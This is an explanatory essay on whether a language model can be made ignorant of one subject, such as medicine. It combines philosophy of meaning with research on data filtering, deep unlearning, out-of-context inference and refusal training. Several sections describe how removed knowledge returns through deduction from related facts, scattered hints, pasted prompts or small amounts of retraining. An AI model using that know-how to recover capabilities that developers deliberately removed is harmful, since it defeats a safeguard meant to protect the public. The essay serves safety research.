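One of Rathi and Radford's models, trained on data filtered to remove medical text, began an answer with "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". The sentence is grammatical, and it is false if it is about bone cysts. But the model may have no beliefs about bone cysts at all, rather than a mistaken one.

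Stich admits that he simplified the case by supposing that Mrs T lost only memories and could reason as well as ever. He also warns that people's judgements about such cases depend on how the question is asked, so he doesn't rest his argument on them alone. Milder cases are harder to judge. When his eight-year-old son said that E = mc², Stich was inclined to think that the boy's belief differed greatly from a physicist's. To share the physicist's belief, the boy would need to learn a lot more physics.

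### Does removing one subject change every word?

Stich's argument is a form of holism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014), meaning holists think that changing the meaning of any one word changes the meanings of all the others. The usual argument is that a word's meaning includes the inferences people draw with it. *Infection* is linked to *fever*, *fever* to *temperature*, and *temperature* to *weather*, and similar chains reach every word in the language. Encyclopaedic semantics, which treats knowledge about a thing as part of the meaning of the word for it, doesn't by itself imply holism.

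Holism owes much to W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson. Ned Block, in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, traces its best-known motive to Quine's view that people can only test statements against experience in groups. If a patient has a fever but tests negative for infection, a doctor can doubt the test, the thermometer or the theory that connects fevers with infections, but doesn't have to reject any particular one. If the meaning of a statement consists in the experiences that would confirm or refute it, as some philosophers thought, then no statement has a meaning by itself.

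Davidson asked how we could understand a stranger. According to *Quine and Davidson on Meaning and Holism*, his approach requires an interpreter to fit one theory to everything the speaker says. Davidson thought that this means taking most of the speaker's beliefs to be true. Someone who knew none of the obvious truths about the earth could hardly have the false belief that it is flat, because nothing would make that belief about the earth. The same doubt applies to the bone cysts. However, Ludwig (1993), in *Is Content Holism Incoherent?*, questions whether Quine or Davidson held the extreme views that critics attribute to them.

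Extreme holism rules out selective learning as well as selective ignorance. On this view, removing medicine changes the meaning of *infection*, which changes the meaning of every other word. The model then can't keep its knowledge of Portuguese history, because the words that express it have changed their meanings too. By the same argument, a medical student who learned about heart valves would lose the Portuguese history she already knew. Since people plainly do learn one subject at a time, there is good reason to doubt extreme holism, and the argument shows little about models in particular.

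Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore have made objections of this kind since the early 1990s. They argue that if every difference in belief is a difference in meaning, two people can never disagree about whether dogs make good pets, because they mean different things by *dog*. They also argue that holism can't explain how people understand new phrases from their parts. People who hear "pet fish" infer that the animal weighs less than three ounces, but they don't infer this from *pet* or *fish* alone. If meaning consisted of such inferences, the meaning of the phrase would not follow from the meanings of its words. Block replies that *pet* could already include the inference "weighs less than three ounces if it's a fish".

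Many holists answer the objection about disagreement by requiring only that meanings be similar, not identical. A doctor and a patient mean nearly the same thing by *fever* because they agree on most of what they would say about it. Henry Jackman (1999), in *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis*, separates the claim that all beliefs help determine meaning from the claim that every change of belief changes meaning. Similarly, every answer in an exam counts towards the total mark, but one more wrong answer often leaves the grade the same.

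On these milder views, selective ignorance is possible to a degree. Removing medical knowledge would change a model's concept of *infection* a good deal, *temperature* slightly and *Portugal* hardly at all. A developer could not guarantee that everything outside medicine would stay unchanged, just as a teacher cannot guarantee that a lesson will affect only what students think about its subject.

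Other philosophers think that only a few inferences matter to a word's meaning, a view called molecularism. Block's example is that *chase* might mean "try to catch". On this view, removing a domain affects only the words whose definitions depend on it. For medicine, there would be few such words as long as the filter keeps *die*. If it removes *die*, it also damages *kill*, *widow*, *inherit*, *ghost* and *assassinate*. Mrs T's problem with *assassinate* was roughly of this kind. Critics object that nobody has found a principled way to decide which inferences count.

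Fodor and Lepore prefer atomism, the view that a word's meaning doesn't depend on other words. As Jackman explains their position, *dog* means dog because of some relation between the word and dogs. Selective ignorance would then be coherent, since a model could lose all its knowledge of fevers and still mean the same thing by *infection*. But it's hard to say what relation a model that learns only from text has to infections, and atomism is also hard to apply to words like *unless*, which don't stand for things in the world.

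### Borrowing a meaning from experts

Perhaps speakers don't need to know much about a thing to talk about it. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, Hilary Putnam (1975) says he can't tell an elm from a beech. His ideas of the two trees are the same, yet when he says *elm*, he is talking about elms. He explains this by a division of linguistic labour. Many people wear gold rings and discuss the price of gold, but they rely on the few who can tell whether a piece of metal is gold.

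By this reasoning, a model trained without medical text might mean infection by *infection*, because the people who wrote its training text used the word that way. But Putnam's examples are about members of a community who could ask an expert if they needed to, and it is debatable whether a language model counts as a member.

Putnam thinks speakers need to know something about what a word refers to. Someone who learns a word from a description usually learns a stereotype, a rough account of what the thing is typically like. The stereotype for *tiger* is detailed enough to recognise one by. For *elm* it is little more than a common tree that loses its leaves, and for *molybdenum* it may be only that it is a metal. Mrs T lacked even that much for *assassination*. Putnam and Stich can both be right about her, because Putnam explains what words refer to and Stich explains what people believe.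 Her word may still have referred to assassinations even though she had no beliefs about them.

Having only a layperson's knowledge of medicine is very different from having none. Most people who have never opened a medical textbook know that a fever makes you feel ill, that doctors prescribe drugs, that some diseases spread and that people die of them. They need this to follow a news report, or to understand that a character in a novel who coughs blood is in danger. Filtering out all of it would leave gaps in a model's understanding of ordinary stories, even if its grammar stayed perfect. Rathi and Radford's filtered models seem to have lost some lay knowledge too, since they answered a question about having a cold as if it were about temperature.

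### Facts that follow from other facts

Suppose a developer does manage to remove a set of facts. The model may be able to work them out again from what remains. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, illustrate this with an invented family. The fact to remove is that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. If the model still knows that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, anyone who gets both facts out of it can restore the missing one. (The rule ignores stepchildren.)

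Now give Wyatt a sister, Nora, so that the model knows five facts:

| Fact | Role |
|---|---|
| Camila's child is Wyatt. | the fact to remove |
| Camila's husband is Xavier. | implies it, together with the next fact |
| Wyatt's father is Xavier. | implies it, together with the previous fact |
| Camila's child is Nora. | implies it, together with the next fact |
| Wyatt's sister is Nora. | implies it, together with the previous fact |

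To make the first fact impossible to deduce, the developer has to remove it along with one fact about Xavier and one about Nora. There are four ways to do this. Wu and colleagues call the result deep unlearning, and they call each set of three facts minimal because the model could still know or deduce the first fact if any of the three were left in place.

They score a method by recall and accuracy. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, using whichever minimal set gives the highest share. Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that the model retains. If a method removes only "Camila's child is Wyatt" and "Wyatt's father is Xavier", recall is 2/3 and accuracy is 1. If it removes all five facts, recall is 1 and accuracy is 0.

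Wu and colleagues taught four models 400 family relationships and 300 other facts about 100 invented people, then tried to remove 55 of the relationships, one at a time. Removing some of them meant removing more than ten facts. None of the four unlearning methods, in any model, both removed at least 80% of the facts it needed to and kept at least 80% of the rest. The best result came from gradient ascent on Llama2-7b, which kept an average of 77% of the other facts once it had removed at least 80% of the necessary ones, still a large loss for removing one relationship. The damage was also greater among facts closely related to the target. In the two larger models, gradient ascent preserved more than 80% of facts such as birthplaces and jobs, but only about 60% of the other family relationships.

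Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tried to reduce this damage in two much larger models, using 100 facts about characters in the Harry Potter novels. Their method searches the model for chains of facts that lead to the target fact and treats each fact as a link between two characters. Among the sets of links whose removal would break every chain, it cuts the one with the lowest total confidence from the model. For comparison, they also tested removing only the targets, and removing the targets along with every supporting fact they had found.

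The table shows their results with gradient ascent. For each chain, the broken-chain score is 1 if the model now gets any fact in the chain wrong. Otherwise, the score is the proportion by which the model's confidence in the chain's weakest fact has fallen.

| Model and facts removed | Broken chains | Answers about nearby facts unchanged | Reasoning test | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, targets only | 0.80 | 89% | 89% | 82% |
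| Qwen3.5-27B, all supporting facts | 0.96 | 71% | 87% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, cheapest cut | 0.93 | 75% | 89% | 81% |
| Gemma4-31B, targets only | 0.55 | 89% | 74% | 75% |
| Gemma4-31B, all supporting facts | 1.00 | 0% | 0% | 74% |
| Gemma4-31B, cheapest cut | 0.69 | 91% | 70% | 76% |

Removing all the supporting facts changed every answer Gemma gave about nearby facts and made it fail every reasoning problem. Its MMLU score barely moved, so a developer who checked only that exam would have missed the damage. The smallest cut avoided this damage but left many chains partly intact, and it worked less well as the number of targets grew. In Qwen, the average score for broken chains fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200, while medicine contains many thousands of facts.

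Many of those facts follow from biology. Anyone who knows that insulin makes cells take up glucose from the blood can work out that insulin lowers blood sugar. But knowing something doesn't include knowing everything that follows from it, just as people who know all the rules of chess don't always know the best move. A model can therefore know biology and be ignorant of medicine without contradiction. Whether the missing facts stay missing depends on how hard they are to work out and how well the model reasons. Selective ignorance requires the model to keep its reasoning ability, so its ignorance will be less stable the better it is at everything else.

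### Hints scattered through the training text

Wu and colleagues considered what someone could deduce from a model's answers. A model can also draw such conclusions during training, without writing out any reasoning. Ghosal and colleagues found a hint of this when a model retrained without a Wikipedia article could still predict some facts that only that article contained. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested this ability directly in *Connecting the Dots*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements about five cities identified only by number. One statement might give the distance between City 50337 and Sydney. All the named cities were at least 2,000 kilometres from the numbered ones, so no single statement revealed much about a numbered city.

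Treutlein and colleagues trained a model on distances to cities identified only by number, such as City 50337 for Paris. When they later asked which cities the numbers stood for, without the distances in the prompt, the model gave the right name 56% of the time. It also tended to pick the right local food over dishes from neighbouring countries. In other tests, models worked out simple mathematical functions from examples of their inputs and outputs, and estimated a coin's bias from the results of single flips. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups these results with a later finding that models can describe behaviour they learned in training without having read a description of it.

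Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable, and they doubted that the models of 2024 could use it to recover hazardous knowledge. They trained their models only on relevant hints, whereas hints about a removed subject would be scattered among billions of irrelevant sentences. GPT-3.5 had also already learned where Paris is and what people eat there, so it only had to match a number to that city. A model trained without medical text would have to form the missing concept itself.

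### A world without zero

In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) tested whether small models could learn to use zero as a number without seeing it used that way in training. They trained the models on sums such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13 and left out every problem containing a zero, except where zero was the last digit of an answer like 10. They then tested them on problems such as 3 − 3 and 2 + 6 + 0. No model learned to solve these, however long it trained on the other sums. Two open models with about a billion parameters also failed, after Zeng and colleagues gave them new symbols for the digits so that they couldn't use what they already knew. Humans also took more than two thousand years to get from the Babylonians' mark for an empty place in a number to Brahmagupta's definition of zero as a number in 628.

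When Zeng and colleagues left out a different digit, the models performed better if the missing digit was in the middle of the range, such as 4 or 5, than if it was 0 or 9. The researchers suggest that a model can fill a gap between familiar digits but can't extend the range. If the same is true of subject knowledge, a model could more easily reconstruct one missing disease among many familiar ones than a whole missing field. However, these models are tiny by current standards and had to answer without writing out intermediate steps, so the experiment provides little evidence about what the best current models could discover.

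The models' ignorance was also easy to undo. When 64 of the 10,000 training problems (0.6%) contained zero, a model that had first learned English solved more than 60% of the test problems, and when 1,024 did, it solved over 90%. This is less impressive than it sounds because each problem came up about 160 times during training, but a filter for a real subject could easily miss 0.6% of the relevant text.

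Models that had first learned English needed about half as many examples of zero as models that hadn't. Zeng and colleagues had removed digits and mathematical symbols from the English text, but number words remained, which may explain part of the advantage. If the result holds more widely, the general language competence that developers most want to keep also helps a model regain a missing subject.

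Rathi and Radford mention an older case in which GPT-2, a 2019 model, was trained on web pages chosen to be in English. Some of those pages quoted a little French, which was enough for the model to learn basic French.

### Reading about the subject in the prompt

Even if no medical text gets past the filter and the model can't infer anything important, a user can paste a chapter on diabetes into the prompt. A model with good general language competence can read the chapter and answer questions about it. The prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model is just as ignorant in the next conversation, but the user already has the answer. Rathi and Radford point out that *Deep Ignorance* found that document filtering doesn't protect against information supplied in the prompt. They also expect that sufficiently capable models might learn a dangerous skill from a few examples found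 with a search tool.

Filtering makes ignorance harder to remove by further training than unlearning does. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, restoring medical ability took 13 times as much medical text after token filtering with replacement as after unlearning with RMU. But ignorance that is fairly stable in the parameters may still not last through a single conversation, so a developer who wants it to last would have to control what the model reads as well as what it learned.

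### Does a model have to know medicine to decline it?

Developers usually want a model to decline questions about the missing subject instead of making up answers. That seems to require identifying which questions belong to the subject. Mrs T did this in a way when Stich asked her whether an assassinated person dies, and she said that she used to know but had forgotten. A model that never learned medicine has no past knowledge of it to recall.

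Rathi and Radford first checked whether their filtered models could tell medical words from others. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, to sort tokens into medical and non-medical. The probe did almost as well with the filtered models as with unfiltered ones, and the gap shrank as the models grew.

Next, they trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer everyday ones. The model trained on text with medical tokens replaced refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more everyday questions. The model trained with loss masking, which could read medical words but never had to predict them, refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model did badly, refusing everyday questions nearly as often as health questions.

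Rathi and Radford think the successful models learned to separate words they had trained on from words they hadn't. This may also explain why document filtering failed, since it leaves many medical words in the training text and so makes the difference less clear. To test the idea, they trained probes to tell papers on neurology from papers on infectious disease. The probes did much worse on the filtered models than on the unfiltered one. The filtered models could recognise a text as medical, but not what kind of medicine it covered.

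A model can refuse all questions about a removed domain, such as medicine, by refusing whatever looks unfamiliar, but it might then also refuse a question about an obscure board game. Rathi and Radford's everyday questions don't test for this. Such a model also couldn't refuse questions about dangerous viruses while answering questions about harmless ones if the filter had removed material on both.

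Some medical questions don't look medical. A parent might ask how much honey to put in a six-month-old's porridge. The right answer is none, because honey can give babies botulism, a dangerous form of poisoning. A model with no medical knowledge would treat this as a cooking question and suggest a teaspoon. It would need some medical knowledge to identify the question as one that calls for a refusal or a warning.

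Research on toxic text, such as insults and threats, supports the same conclusion. Rathi and Radford cite studies by Shayne Longpre and colleagues and by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who found that models trained on less toxic text were worse at recognising toxicity and harder to train to respond to it properly. Toxic remarks mostly consist of ordinary words that the model has seen in harmless sentences, so it can't rely on unfamiliar vocabulary to recognise them and needs examples of the toxic use itself.

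Hazardous knowledge could resemble either case. If a developer removes all of virology, the vocabulary will be unfamiliar and the model can learn to decline the whole subject. But if the developer removes only the dangerous part, most of the words in a dangerous question will be familiar, as they are in toxic text. A more precise filter may therefore make hazardous questions harder for the model to recognise.

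### What a layperson knows

The least demanding version of selective ignorance is a layperson's competence without an expert's knowledge. In medicine, the model's knowledge would include the facts that insulin treats diabetes, infections spread, babies shouldn't have honey and severe chest pain is a reason to call an ambulance. It would exclude doses, surgical procedures and how to read a scan.

Billions of people are in this state, so it's coherent. The model would know enough about *infection* to have beliefs about infections, and it would depend on experts for the rest, as Putnam depends on them to tell elms from beeches. It could also recognise more of the questions it should decline, including some that contain no medical terms. This version doesn't solve the problem of stability, because a good reasoner with a biology textbook could still work out some of what experts know. But the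 developer would no longer have to remove all the everyday facts that imply medical ones.

Building such a model would require a filter that sorts text by level of expertise as well as by subject. It would keep a novel in which someone catches pneumonia but remove the guidelines for treating it. Rathi and Radford's filter does this to a small extent, because their definition of medicine excludes everyday references to the body. They also suggest that a company could offer the filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. They find that a developer could add the missing material later without training from scratch.

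The tests would also have to change, because a layperson and a model that doesn't know a cold is an illness would both be expected to score at chance level on medical licensing exams. A developer could instead give the model and a group of people without medical training the same everyday health questions and aim for similar scores.

Keeping lay text would also protect everyday patterns such as *came down with the flu* and *running a temperature*. The model would probably not learn *status post*, but most English speakers don't learn it either.
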